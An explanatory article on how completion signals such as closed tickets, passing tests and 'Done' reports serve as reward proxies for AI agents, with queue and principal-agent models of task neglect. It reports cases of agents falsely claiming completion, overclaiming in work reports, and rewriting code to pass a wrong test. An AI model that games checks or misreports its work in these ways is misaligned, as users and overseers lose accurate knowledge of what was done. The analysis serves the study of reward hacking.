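# Completion signals as reward proxies in deployed assistant agents

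## What a completion signal is and how it can guide an assistant agent

A completion signal is an observable sign that a task is finished, such as a support ticket marked "closed", a passing software test or a message that reads "Done". Companies use these signals to train, price and instruct assistant agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks for a user over many steps with tools such as files, email or a ticket system. Companies rely on the signals because they take much less effort to check than the work itself. But a signal can also appear when some or all of the work is missing, and training or instructions that favour the signal can lead an agent to produce it without finishing the work.

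The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* describes AI agents more broadly, as "systems that perceive and act on their environment with a degree of autonomy". Nearly every current assistant agent is built around a large language model, a program that turns input text into output text using billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Surrounding software carries out the commands that the model writes (open this file, send this email) and returns the results to it, and this repeats until the model stops. The autonomy matters because the user no longer watches each step. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes developers who hand off a task and come back to a report, so they mostly see the work's completion signals.

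### True objectives, proxies and rewards

The true objective is what the user, or the organisation that deploys the agent, wants done, including the parts that are hard to measure. A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for it. For example, a software company that wants programs that work for its customers might measure whether they pass a set of tests. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines a proxy as faulty when it fails to rank outputs in the same order as the true objective. This often happens because a simple score lumps different behaviours together. A checker that looks only at the final answer, for instance, can give a valid proof and a fabricated argument the same mark.

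Proxies matter most in reinforcement learning, a kind of training that makes behaviour more likely when it leads to a higher score, called the reward. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, gives an example from the code editor Cursor, whose Tab feature suggests the programmer's next edit. Tab is much simpler than an assistant agent, but the same training principle applies. In the example, the reward is 0.75 when the user accepts a suggestion, −0.25 when the user rejects it, and 0 when Tab shows nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for showing the suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25, which is +0.15 at a 40% chance and −0.15 at a 10% chance. A model that maximises this reward will therefore show a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is at least 25%.

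Cursor's actual reward is more complicated, but the model trained with it makes 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. The model learned when to show nothing from the scores, without a hand-written rule. But the scores depend on whether users press a key to accept a suggestion, so if users tended to accept code with a subtle bug, the same training would make such code more likely. Scoring well on a proxy in a way that defeats the true objective is called reward hacking. It is one case of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what it stood for once people use it as a target.

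### Kinds of completion signal

Ticket status is the most familiar completion signal in offices. The software company Intercom sells a customer-service agent named Fin. According to Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes*, a conversation with Fin counts as resolved if the customer confirms that the answer helped or leaves without asking for more, which Intercom calls an "assumed resolution". This includes customers who give up in annoyance, unless Fin detects the frustration and passes the conversation to a human. Intercom removes a resolution from the count if the customer returns to the same conversation for more help, but not if the customer takes the problem elsewhere.

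In programming, the usual completion signal is a passing test. *COBALT* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a method for training models to write and repair programs, uses the share of hidden tests that a program passes as the reward. This signal is stricter than a customer's silence because the program has to run and give the right output, but it covers only the inputs included in the tests.

A ticked to-do item is weaker evidence. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can keep a written list whose items move from pending to in progress to completed, though with Anthropic's newer models it does so only if a developer turns the list on. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude marks an item completed once the task has finished successfully, so the agent that does the work also judges whether it is done. An accepted edit, as in Cursor Tab, at least comes from a person, but it records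 that person's approval at one moment, often before anyone has run the code.

Another signal is the agent's own final report, which can accompany any kind of task. One case in Yang and colleagues' collection shows that even several signals together may not establish that a task was done. A user wanted an agent to update a pull request, a proposed set of changes to a shared body of code. The agent merged the changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result to the server and reported "Done". But the pull request tracked an outside contributor's copy of the code, and the agent had pushed to the main repository instead, so the pull request was unchanged.

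An agent can tick an item or write "Done" with the same small effort whether or not it has done the work. To turn a failing test into a passing one, it has to change something, even if only the test. Signals that the agent writes about itself are therefore probably the least reliable, although the pull request shows that external signals can also mislead.

A completion count is the number of completion signals in a period. Every task counts equally, so a password reset and a six-week audit each add one.

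### Three places where a count can act as a target

A completion count can influence an agent through its training reward, the deployer's metrics and prices, or the instructions it receives while it works. Only the training reward changes the model itself. Reinforcement learning adjusts the weights, and the adjusted model is then used in every later conversation, including those where nobody counts completions.

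Intercom charges $0.99 for a resolution, however long the answer. A price like this does not change a model's weights, but it can influence the agent indirectly by affecting which agent a manager buys, how an engineer words its instructions, and how readily it hands a customer over to human staff. The details of the price can therefore matter a good deal. Under Intercom's terms, the company earns the fee if a customer goes silent after an answer, but not after a clarifying question. This gives Intercom some reason to prefer an agent that answers over one that asks. It does not establish that Intercom has tuned its agent, Fin, accordingly, and the company also has a reason not to, since customers who feel cheated can cancel.

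Metrics without a price attached work in much the same way. The software company Salesforce counts "agentic work units", and its *What is an Agentic Work Unit (AWU)?* defines one as "one discrete task accomplished by an AI agent". Its examples are smaller than that phrase suggests: processing a prompt, completing a chain of reasoning, invoking a tool. Axios reported in *Salesforce takes on "tokenmaxxing"* (2026) that Salesforce wants the unit to replace counts of tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Counting completed actions is an improvement, because tokens measure only consumption, but an agent can invoke a tool without solving the problem.

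Users can also give an agent a completion condition directly, as a run-time instruction. In Claude Code, the user sets the condition with the /goal command, and the agent keeps working turn after turn until it holds. One use Anthropic suggests is working through a backlog of issues "until the queue is empty". After each turn, a second, smaller model reads the conversation and classifies the condition as met, not yet met or impossible. This model cannot open files or run commands, so its verdict depends only on what the agent has shown in the conversation. An empty queue satisfies the condition whether the agent fixed the issues or merely closed them. Anthropic advises users to state how the agent should prove the result and what must not change along the way. These additions make it less likely that the agent will meet the condition without doing what the user intended, but they don't rule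 it out.

Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026) argue in *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* that a prompt is a proxy for the user's intention, just as a training reward is a proxy for the true objective. The user has a full picture of the result in mind, including alternatives already ruled out, but writes down only a fraction of it. An agent can therefore do what the prompt says and still miss the intention. Belenky et al. consider this failure structurally identical to reward hacking in training.

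Chen and colleagues distinguish reward hacking during training, which works through updates to the weights, from in-context reward hacking, which needs no update. The two may have the same structure, but their consequences differ. In their example, a model writes a program that passes every correct test, visible and hidden. When the model then receives feedback from an incorrect test, it rewrites the program to pass that test, and the new version fails most of the hidden ones. Correcting the test would have prevented the problem, and the model is unchanged once the conversation ends. Reward hacking learned in training is stored in the weights, so rewording the request does not remove it.

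The three places also affect one another. Chen and colleagues found that training on examples with wrong tests mixed in made their models more resistant to misleading feedback, so training shapes how an agent responds to a target at run time. Deployment can also affect training, because a figure on a deployer's dashboard can be used as a training reward. Cursor turns users' responses to its coding agent into rewards and can ship a retrained version every five hours, as Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*.

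### Task neglect, partial completion and false completion

An agent can raise its completion count while doing worse on the true objective in several ways. This section names three of them, using invented office examples.

*Task neglect* means leaving an important task undone while finishing easier ones. For example, an office manager gives an agent ten tasks on Monday. By Friday it has booked the rooms, forwarded the invoices and closed seven other small requests, but it has not started investigating why a supplier has been overcharging the firm for a year.

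*Partial completion* means doing the quick or visible parts of a task and skipping the rest. For example, an agent asked to list the renewal dates in forty contracts and flag any risky clauses might fill in the dates, which a text search can find, but never read the clauses.

*False completion* means producing the completion signal although the work was not done. The agent ticks "clients notified" and has sent no email.

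Partial and false completion can occur together, as they would if the agent in the contract example also wrote that it had reviewed all forty contracts in full. Yang and colleagues describe a real case of this. A user wanted a dropdown menu for choosing domains. The agent changed one form and the server code behind it, the program built without errors, and the agent reported, "All changes are in place". But the separate controls for adding and editing entries on the same page still had plain text boxes.

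Overclaiming is a false completion that takes the form of a statement in the final report that the agent's own record contradicts. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) defines it by comparing the report with the log of what the agent did, without reference to intent. An agent that says it read a file it never opened has overclaimed, even if its conclusions are right. In the paper's terms, a report that doesn't mention a gap is an "omission", and one that discloses it is an "admission". Overclaims and omissions both count as misleading, and 80.4% of the incomplete reviews in the paper's tests were misleading in this sense.

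### Inability, hallucination and flattery

An agent may leave work undone because it cannot do it. Smyth and colleagues tried to rule this out. Their agents had to review collections of files, and the researchers checked that each collection fitted within every model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. They also planted defects in the files and confirmed that a model could find each defect when given only the relevant files. This is a sensible test in general, because if an agent can do the skipped part when given only that part, inability is a poor explanation for the skipping.

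Honest error is harder to separate out. Yang and colleagues count as unfaithful any claim about the work that is false or unsupported by the records, so their category includes more than overclaiming. In one of their cases, an agent added code to create missing database tables and said the tables would now exist. But the code discarded every instruction because each block began with a comment. The agent had made the change it described but was wrong about the effect, and a completion count may have had nothing to do with that mistake.

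Hallucination, in the usual sense, is a false statement that one checks against the input or facts about the world, such as a citation to a court case that never took place. Smyth and colleagues point out that one checks an overclaim against the agent's own record of its actions, which the agent already has in its context. The two therefore differ in the evidence that refutes them, though they may or may not have a common cause inside the model.

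Smyth and colleagues define sycophancy, the term researchers use for flattering the user, as echoing a view the user has expressed. Their prompts contained no such views, so the overclaims they found don't count as sycophancy under that definition. But the definition is rather narrow, because someone who hands over a task hopes to hear that it is finished, and a false "Done" may please them in the same way as false agreement.

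An agent that stops early and says so is the hardest case to classify. Suppose it reads twenty-five of the forty contracts, stops, and reports that fifteen remain unread. This is not false completion. Smyth and colleagues exclude it from overclaiming, and Yang and colleagues note that an agent can report an unfinished task accurately. Such admissions seem to be reliable. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a test of whether coding agents can build other agents to order, nine of the builders' final reports conflicted with the records, and all nine claimed completion. None of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure conflicted with the records.

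Whether the early stop is partial completion depends on what the agent skipped and why. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrapped up tasks prematurely as it neared the limit of its context window, and that engineers addressed this by resetting the context. An agent that stops for that reason is not trying to raise a completion count. A completion count also explains the behaviour badly if only a finished review earns a mark, because an agent that admits to fifteen unread contracts forgoes that mark. But if each contract earns its own tick, the agent can collect twenty-five ticks by reading the twenty-five shortest and neglect the long ones, while honestly reporting them as unread.

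## Why counting finished tasks favours short tasks over important ones

The arithmetic that favours the shortest contracts applies to any agent with a list of tasks that take different amounts of time. A simple queue model shows why, and how large the effect can be.

### The count as an unweighted sum

Suppose an agent works through a queue one task at a time. Task i takes dᵢ hours and is worth vᵢ to the user. The true objective is the sum of vᵢ over the tasks finished in a given number of hours. The completion count is the same sum with every vᵢ set to 1.

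Counting finished tasks is a familiar kind of proxy, one that gives every task equal weight. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* describes someone who cares about a weighted sum αx + βy, has no idea what the weights are, and uses x + y instead. Neth also describes a university department that maximises its number of publications and ends up flooding journals with variations of the same paper. A flat fee per resolution, like Intercom's, gives every resolution the same weight in dollars.

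An agent maximises the count by taking the shortest task first. If any ten tasks fit into a week, the ten shortest also fit, because their total duration cannot be larger, so no other order finishes more tasks. This order does not depend on the values vᵢ, so a task could become a thousand times more valuable without moving up the queue.

### Smith's rule

Users usually care how soon valuable work gets done, as well as whether it gets done. One way to measure this is to multiply each task's finishing time by its value and add up the results. A good task order keeps this total, the value-weighted delay, small.

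The best order follows from comparing two neighbouring tasks, a and b. Putting a first delays b by dₐ hours, which adds v_b × dₐ to the total value-weighted delay. Putting b first adds vₐ × d_b instead. Every other task finishes at the same time either way. So a should go first if vₐ × d_b is larger than v_b × dₐ, or equivalently if vₐ/dₐ is larger than v_b/d_b. Any order that isn't sorted by value per hour contains a neighbouring pair that the agent could swap to reduce the total, so the best order runs from the highest value per hour to the lowest. Scheduling theorists call this Smith's rule.

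For example, a six-hour audit worth 12 is worth 2 per hour, while a one-hour password problem worth 1 is worth 1 per hour. Doing the audit first gives a value-weighted delay of 12 × 6 + 1 × 7 = 79, compared with 1 × 1 + 12 × 7 = 85 for fixing the password first. An agent guided by the count would still fix the password first.

Rusou, Amar and Ayal (2020), in *The psychology of task management*, apply much the same standard to people, who should in principle start with the task that has the best ratio of benefit to cost. But Smith's rule assumes a fixed list of tasks without deadlines. If the work must stop at a fixed hour, a long task may not fit into the time left, so choosing by value per hour is a good guide but doesn't always give the best result.

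### A week with one long task

Suppose an agent works 40 hours a week and receives 40 new one-hour tasks each week, each worth 1. It also has one 20-hour task worth 100, such as finding out why a supplier has been overcharging the firm.

If the agent does only short tasks, it finishes 40 in the week, with a total value of 40. If it also does the long task, it has 20 hours left for short ones and finishes 21 tasks, with a total value of 120. Doing the long task therefore triples the value of the week's work but almost halves the number of finished tasks.

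Another 40 short tasks arrive every Monday, so the agent never has a quieter week for the long task. Doing it always means giving up 20 completions to gain one. An agent that maximises the count will therefore never do the long task, a problem computer scientists call starvation.

If completions were weighted, the long task would need a weight above 20 to be chosen, since it displaces 20 short tasks. Its true value of 100 is well above that. If the displaced tasks don't lapse, the agent will always be 20 short tasks behind. Smith's rule still puts the long task first, because it is better to delay tasks worth 20 in total than a task worth 100.

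The long task looks worse when the count covers a shorter period. Over 52 weeks, an agent that does the long task once finishes 2,061 tasks instead of 2,080, a drop of under 1%. A manager comparing yearly totals would hardly notice, but in the weekly totals the agent would appear to have done only about half its work that week. Short measuring periods should therefore make task neglect more tempting for anyone who tunes or chooses agents by their counts.

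Starvation also depends on a full queue. If only 35 short tasks arrived each week, the agent would have five spare hours a week and could finish the long task in four weeks, provided it could pause and resume the work. One could therefore object that the model doesn't apply to software at all, because a company can run a second copy of an agent for the long task, which it can't do with an employee.

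But copies cost money, and they often share usage limits. *R^3-Bench* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that more than 10% of users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, manage at least three agents at once in a given week, and notes that such workloads draw on finite quotas and computing capacity. The "hours" in the model can also be dollars or tokens. The count does no harm to the long task if the budget is large enough for everything, but otherwise the same trade-off returns.

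### When long tasks can fail

So far we have assumed that the agent always succeeds. Suppose instead that each hour of work carries an independent 5% chance of a mistake that ruins the task, and that the agent discovers the mistake only at the end. A one-hour task then succeeds 95% of the time, while a 20-hour task succeeds with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 36%.

| | One-hour task | 20-hour task |
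|---|---|---|
| Value if finished | 1 | 100 |
| Chance of success | 95% | 36% |
| Completions per hour | 0.95 | 0.018 |
| Value per hour | 0.95 | 1.79 |

The long task is still worth nearly twice as much per hour as the short ones. But the risk of failure strengthens the count's bias against long tasks. The long task now does 53 times worse on the count, up from 20 times, so it would need a weight above 53 to be chosen.

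Some of this comes from assuming that the agent works all 20 hours before it discovers the mistake. If it instead stopped at the end of the hour in which the mistake happened, it would spend an average of 12.8 hours on the long task, and the value per hour would rise to about 2.79. Early checks are therefore worth more on long tasks than on short ones.

In this example, if the agent's failure rate is above about 8% per hour, the short tasks give more value as well as more completions, so leaving the long task alone is justified. An agent that avoids a long task may therefore be judging its own abilities sensibly, but to an observer this can look the same as chasing a count. Cursor, for instance, found that its coding model had learned to avoid tasks it was likely to fail, but we can't tell from that alone whether the user would have wanted it to try.

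### When a count is a good target

A count works well if the tasks have roughly equal value and people want short waits. With equal values, Smith's rule becomes shortest-first, so the order that maximises the count also minimises the average wait. KC, Staats and colleagues (2017) note in *Task Selection and Workload* that practitioners commonly learn shortest-first for this reason. A help desk that resets passwords and unlocks accounts is a reasonable example. No customer's problem there is far more important than another's, and a customer with a two-minute problem shouldn't have to wait behind one with a two-hour problem.

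Even when tasks differ in value, doing the shortest first is the right order as long as the shorter tasks are worth more per hour. It goes wrong when some long tasks are worth more per hour than short ones. This is probably true of audits, security reviews and investigations of recurring faults, because one of them can prevent many later problems.

Whether a count does harm depends on what it replaces, and even a bad one can leave the user better off than before. A firm whose agent finishes 40 small tasks a week and neglects the supplier problem has gained 40 units of value if nobody was doing this work previously. If an employee used to handle the supplier problem and half of the small tasks, the firm has lost 80 in the week when the supplier problem came up. Neth makes this point with a model in which true value is the sum of two features, happiness and beauty. Someone who maximises happiness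 alone ends up with a total of about 4.25, which is a gain from a starting point of 4 but a loss from 6.

### Would weights solve the problem?

One solution is to weight tasks by importance instead of counting them equally. If the long task earned 100 points, an agent that maximised points would do it first. The weights needn't be accurate. In the example without failures, any weight above 20 leads to the same decision, so a manager who guessed 50 or 500 would do as well as one who knew the true value. Three rough levels of importance might be enough for many offices.

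But someone has to set each task's weight, and people often count tasks because they don't know what the weights should be. For example, the value of investigating an overcharge depends on what the investigation finds. If the people who submit tasks choose the weights, each has a reason to mark their own request as important. If the agent chooses them, it can give high weights to whatever it is about to finish, which is the same weakness as letting it mark its own tasks as finished.

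Smith's rule also requires durations, and agents may misjudge these. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (2026) tested models on six tasks that used tools, such as building a web page and debugging a multi-file project. GPT-4o, now an old model, gave "30 seconds" as the duration of tasks that had run for ten minutes. If an agent thinks every task takes a twentieth of its real time, the ratios all change by the same factor and the order stays the same. But an agent that overestimates long tasks more than short ones will put off the long ones even with perfect weights.

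Another reply is to split the long task into 20 one-hour pieces, each with its own completion signal. KC and colleagues recommend something similar for human workers, partly because finishing things feels good. Splitting removes the count's penalty on the long task, since an hour of investigation now earns one tick, the same as a password reset. But the hour of investigation is worth five times as much, and any task that takes less than an hour still earns ticks at a faster rate.

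Splitting tasks also makes the count easier to inflate. If the agent can open its own tickets, it can divide a password reset into "identify user", "reset password", "notify user" and "close request", and get credit for four completions instead of one. Dividing the original task's weight among the pieces can prevent this, because value per hour then stays the same. But if the work has value only when it is complete, divided weights still reward the agent for unfinished work. The agent can skip the hardest piece of an investigation and get credit for the other nineteen, even though the firm may still not know why it was overcharged.

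Weighting tasks and splitting them can each improve on a plain count of finished tasks. Rough weights are probably good enough for a stable set of well-understood tasks, but they work less well for unusual tasks whose value nobody knows in advance.

### What people do when they can choose

The model shows what an agent would do if it maximised the number of tasks it finished. It does not show whether real workers drift towards easy tasks, and most of the direct evidence on that is about people.

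KC and colleagues studied the emergency department of a large hospital on the US East Coast. Doctors there chose their next patient from a shared electronic queue, after a triage nurse had recorded each case's severity. The researchers treated low-severity patients as the easy tasks and analysed more than 90,000 visits over two years. Because patients arrive at random, the mix of people waiting should not depend on how busy a doctor is.

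Busier doctors chose easier patients. The average doctor had 4.3 patients at a time, and each additional patient raised the odds of picking an easy one by 18%. For example, a 20% chance would become about 23%. Easy patients left sooner, so choosing them raised productivity in the short run.

The longer-run results were the opposite. The researchers split the doctors into two halves by how strongly they turned to easy patients when busy. The half with the stronger tendency took about 5.6% longer per patient, after adjustment for difficulty, and generated less billable work per patient. KC and colleagues suggest that these doctors learned less because they saw fewer hard cases. That is plausible, but nobody assigned the doctors to the two groups, so slower doctors may instead prefer easy patients.

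In 2020 the same researchers published a revised version, also called *Task Selection and Workload*, with six years of hospital data. It contains the result closest to the queue model. Choosing easier patients at first appeared to increase the number of patients treated per shift, but after the researchers adjusted for case complexity, it was associated with lower throughput.

Both versions add laboratory experiments to explain the behaviour, but these are weaker. In the 2017 version, 232 participants typed out a page of text, half of them while also counting words in a song. All then chose between a hard and an easy version of a word puzzle. The hard version was chosen by 14.4% of those who had counted words and 38.8% of the others. The 2017 version attributes the effect to good feelings about finishing and finds no support for a sense of progress as the cause. The 2020 version attributes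 it to fatigue and a sense of progress.

One of the researchers, Francesca Gino, has been accused of fabricating data in other papers, which Gino denies. On Many Co-Authors, a website where Gino's collaborators disclose who handled the data in their joint work, the other three researchers report that Gino had no part in collecting the hospital data. But Gino was involved in collecting the laboratory data, and the other three never had access to the raw files. The hospital findings don't depend on those files, so they deserve more confidence than the explanation for them.

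Other research suggests that short deadlines can also distract people from value. *The Mere Urgency Effect* (Zhu, Yang and Hsee, 2018) reports five experiments on choices between urgent and important tasks. *Why we prioritise urgency over importance* (Williams) describes one design in which participants typed strings of letters backwards for either 12 or 16 cents. When the 12-cent option had a five-minute deadline, 35.3% of participants chose it, compared with 13.9% when the deadline was 50 minutes. In another test the figures were 48.1% and 7.3%.

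The deadlines should have made no difference, because everyone had more than enough time. In a version that Government Executive (2018) describes, the task took three minutes and the "urgent" deadline was ten minutes, but more people still chose the urgent task, in one case for a $20 gift card over one worth $25. *People tend to choose impractical and ineffective approaches to tasks and deadlines* (Ercolano, 2018) reports that the effect was stronger in people who felt generally busy, and that it shrank when the researchers reminded participants of the payoffs at the moment of choice.

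This evidence is about deadlines rather than short tasks, since the urgent option took no less work. But it does suggest that people neglect value partly because something else is more visible, and that showing them the value at the right time helps. The bias is also not inevitable. In *Navigating the Balance Between Urgency and Importance*, participants played a game where they finished tasks with different deadlines and point values. Those who could plan the order in advance balanced deadlines and points almost optimally.

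The human studies don't establish how an AI agent will behave. Language models have no known counterpart to fatigue or pleasure in finishing that would make them choose easy tasks. A model might imitate people's habit of choosing easy tasks, since it learned from text that people wrote, but the human studies can't test that. The studies also didn't compare people who earned credit for each finished task with people who didn't, so they don't isolate the effect of a completion count even in people.

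### What agents do when they can choose

No one seems to have published an experiment that rewards language-model agents for the number of tasks they finish from a mix of short, low-value tasks and long, high-value ones. Several tests from 2026 include parts of this design.

The test in *TRIAGE* (Al Nazi and Roy Dipta, 2026) has the closest set-up. A model receives a set of problems, each worth a set number of points, and a limited number of tokens for solving them. Before attempting any, it must write a plan that states which problems it will try, in what order, and how many tokens each will get. The researchers then calculate how many points the plan would earn, using records of which problems the same model had solved before and how many tokens it had used.

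The researchers tested 20 models on mathematics, science, programming and expert knowledge, and found substantial gaps between the models' plans and the best possible ones. The plans did even worse when the researchers held the models to their own token allocations. But the overall score measures only how much value a plan loses, so it doesn't show which kind of task the plan favours. A model that wastes its token budget on one hopeless problem can score the same as a model that spends it on trivial ones. The test also rewards points rather than the number of tasks finished, so it can't show what rewarding a plain count would do.

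The benchmark by Wang, Ma and colleagues uses a plain count. Each contest has six problems worth one point each: three easy, two medium and one hard. Difficulty is based on how much text other models needed to solve each problem, and the model being tested isn't told the ratings. All six problems share one budget, set at either 20% or 80% of what the model would normally use. To get the highest score, a model should start with the problems that use the least of the budget.

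The models did not divide the budget very well. An "oracle", which divides the budget in the best way given a model's record on each problem alone, did better than the models in 71 of 72 comparisons and tied in the other. Some gap is to be expected, because the oracle uses information that the models lack. But with the larger budget and no tools, even an equal division beat three of the six main models. With the smaller budget, when a model missed a problem that the oracle would have given part of the budget, the most common reason was that the model had used up the budget on other problems.

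These results are a reason not to read the queue model as a prediction. Working shortest-first is the best policy when the score is a count of finished tasks, but an agent has to recognise which tasks are short and stop working on the others, and these models often failed to do so. Training might change that, because reinforcement learning on a completion count would favour whatever choices raised the count, even if the model couldn't work out the policy for itself. The models weren't trained on the benchmark's score, so the results don't show whether this would happen.

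Some evidence also suggests that models prefer less of certain kinds of work even when finished tasks aren't counted. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) offered 20 models a choice between two versions of the same task, one twice as long as the other, and each model then had to do the version it chose. Some tasks were tedious, such as sorting words into alphabetical order or converting temperatures, and others were creative, such as writing metaphors. When tedious and creative tasks required the same length of output, the models usually chose the shorter version more often for the tedious ones, and this difference tended to be larger in more capable models.

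The longer version offered no extra value, so choosing the shorter one harmed nobody and shouldn't be called task neglect. But if agents show the same tendency in real queues, they could leave a long, tedious audit undone even when nobody counts completions. An experimenter who found an agent avoiding such an audit would have to rule out this tendency before blaming the count.

Agents can also fail to put the right task first because they handle multiple tasks badly in general. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do et al., 2026) tested nine models in simulated situations that lasted seven to ten days. On a measure of whether the agent put urgent work first and deferred competing tasks, Claude Opus 5 scored 51.7% and every other model scored below 20%. The models ran with extended reasoning switched off, and the measure concerns deadlines and resources rather than task length, but the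 results show that agents can get priorities wrong even without a completion count to explain it.

*CORPGEN* (2026), a simulation of office work, suggests one reason. Three separately built agents, all designed for one long task at a time, did much worse when they had many tasks in progress. An agent with a single task only has to decide on the next step, but with many tasks it has to reconsider all of its priorities each time and keep the details of one task from interfering with another, so an important task may get lost.

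An experiment could separate these explanations fairly easily. It would give the same agent the 40 short tasks and the 20-hour one, state their values, and change only whether the agent earns credit for tasks finished or for value. It would then repeat the test while raising the long task's value from 10 to 1,000. If the agent never failed and managed its time well, it should take up the long task once that task was worth more than 20 when credited for value, but ignore it at every value when credited for the count. An agent that was overloaded, or averse to tedious work, should neglect the long task about equally under both kinds of credit.

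## How effort moves to the measured part of a task

An agent that favours its completion count can leave a long task undone, or it can start the task and put its effort into the parts that are measured. Economists have worked out when employees would do the latter, and most of the reasoning also applies to software.

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with a dispute about paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected the pay to make teachers work harder. Opponents expected teachers to drill the basic skills that the tests cover and give up on curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't cover. The paper's model gives conditions under which the opponents are right.

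### One reward and two activities

Suppose an agent is writing a market report. It spends m hours writing sections and u hours checking the facts in them. Its score counts the sections it delivers, so writing is the measured activity and checking is the unmeasured one. The agent earns a reward of a for each hour of writing, plus a fixed payment b. It also bears a cost C that depends only on its total hours, so an hour of checking costs as much as an hour of writing. The agent chooses m and u to maximise

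am + b − C(m + u).

If an agent that does some checking moves an hour from checking to writing, its total hours stay the same, and so does its cost, but its reward rises by a. It therefore gains by moving hours until it does no checking, however small a is. At one cent an hour it already does no checking, and raising the reward to $100 an hour only makes it write for longer.

Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people will happily do some work for a fixed wage. Suppose the agent would willingly work 8 hours, and that working T hours costs it (T − 8)²/2. If a, the reward per hour of writing, is zero, the agent works 8 hours and doesn't mind how it divides them, so it can follow the user's instruction to check the facts. If a is 2, it works 10 hours, because any more work would cost it more than 2 per hour, and it spends all 10 on writing.

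If each section takes an hour to write and an hour to check, the user gets four checked sections without the reward and ten unchecked ones with it. If unchecked sections are worthless, the best reward is therefore zero. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove this for a building contractor whose finishing date is easy to measure but whose attention to detail isn't. They suggest this is why home-remodelling contracts rarely include a bonus for finishing on time.

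The reward hurts the user only if the unmeasured part, checking, is essential. If an unchecked section is worth more than 40% of a checked one, ten unchecked sections are worth more than four checked ones, and the reward helps the user (ignoring the agent's extra effort). That might be true of a brainstorming document, but hardly of a report that a firm will submit to a court.

The all-or-nothing shift to writing also depends on the two activities competing fully for the same hours. In a more general version of the model, they compete only partly, and the agent does some checking of its own accord. If the score is free of random error, the best reward for an hour of writing is the value of that hour minus the value of the checking it displaces. Suppose an hour of writing is worth 10, an hour of checking is worth 16, and each extra hour of writing displaces half an hour of checking. The best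 reward is 10 − 8 = 2, much less than the writing is worth.

Economists call two activities complements when effort on one makes the other easier, and substitutes when it makes the other harder (*Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems*, 2026). For example, a coding agent that runs its program to look for faults may also pass the tests sooner. If so, a strong reward for passing tests also encourages the checking, and the formula gives a reward above 10.

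Economists often explain weak incentives by workers' dislike of risky pay. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that their result doesn't need this assumption, which matters here because there is no obvious reason to think software dislikes risk. Their assumption that the agent does some work unpaid is harder to apply to a model. In reinforcement learning, the closest equivalent to a zero reward is leaving the section count out of the score. Leaving it out makes sense only if the model already does useful work when asked, as models trained to follow instructions usually do.

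### A version for AI agents

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, adapt the model to AI. They start from five assumptions, which they call axioms:

1. An agent's output has several qualities, such as accuracy and readability.
2. The evaluation covers only some of them.
3. The evaluation influences how the agent divides its effort.
4. The agent's effort is limited.
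5. Tools that work together create new qualities to evaluate.

The fifth matters only for their argument about tools. They also assume that effort on each quality has diminishing returns, and that effort on one quality doesn't improve another.

Unlike the agent in the original model, the agent in this one gives some weight to the true objective. It gives the score a weight of λ, a number between 0 and 1, and the true objective a weight of 1 − λ. If quality i has a true value of wᵢ and the evaluation rewards it at rᵢ, the agent acts as if the quality were worth λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ. If the evaluation doesn't cover the quality, rᵢ is zero and the agent acts as if the quality were worth only (1 − λ)wᵢ.

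Dividing this by the true value gives the paper's *distortion index*:

- Dᵢ = λrᵢ/wᵢ + (1 − λ) for a quality that the evaluation covers
- Dᵢ = 1 − λ for a quality that it doesn't cover

Suppose writing and checking both have a true value of 1, the evaluation rewards writing at 1, and λ is 0.5. The index is then 1 for writing and 0.5 for checking. How the agent divides its hours also depends on how quickly returns diminish. If each quality grows with the square root of the hours spent on it, an agent with 10 hours will spend 8 on writing and 2 on checking, although an even split would be best. The resulting report is worth about 5% less than the best possible one. If λ is 0.9, the agent spends only six minutes on checking, and the report loses 23% of its potential value.

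These losses are moderate because the model adds the qualities together, so a report with no checking still has some value. In the contractor example, the unmeasured part was essential, and neglecting it left the work with no value. Anyone applying either model to a real task has to decide which case the task more closely resembles.

The paper's central result, that uncovered qualities get too little effort, follows from its assumptions. It depends on λ being above zero and on effort being scarce, although Wang and Huang describe it as inevitable for any optimised agent. They acknowledge that the result weakens if effort on a covered quality improves an uncovered one.

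The paper says the index can be calculated before deployment, by examining how the reward responds to each quality and asking experts or users what each is worth. This could help find neglected qualities, but the paper overstates what the index shows. It says that a quality with a higher index gets more effort, which is true only if the qualities have equal true values. If checking were worth four times as much as writing, the agent would spend 8 of its 10 hours on checking, even though checking would still have the lower index. (The ideal would be about 9.4 hours.) An index above 1 also doesn't always mean too much effort, because a quality with an index of 1.5 can lose effort to one with an index of 3.

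Estimating λ is another difficulty. Wang and Huang suggest comparing the agent's behaviour with and without evaluation, but they report no experiments.

### Why more tools could make evaluation less complete

An agent with ten tools can misuse any one of them. It can also combine two of them badly, for instance by searching a customer database correctly and then pasting the wrong customer's address into an email. Wang and Huang therefore count at least one quality for each tool and one for each pair of tools that interact.

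The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of tools. Suppose every pair interacts and the evaluators can cover two qualities per tool. They cover 20 of 55 qualities (36%) with 10 tools, but only 100 of 1,275 (8%) with 50. The share approaches zero unless spending on evaluation also grows with the square of the number of tools, and Wang and Huang think few companies could sustain that.

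The arithmetic is right, but it counts every quality equally. Many pairs of tools may hardly matter, and an agent with 50 tools might use four on a typical task.

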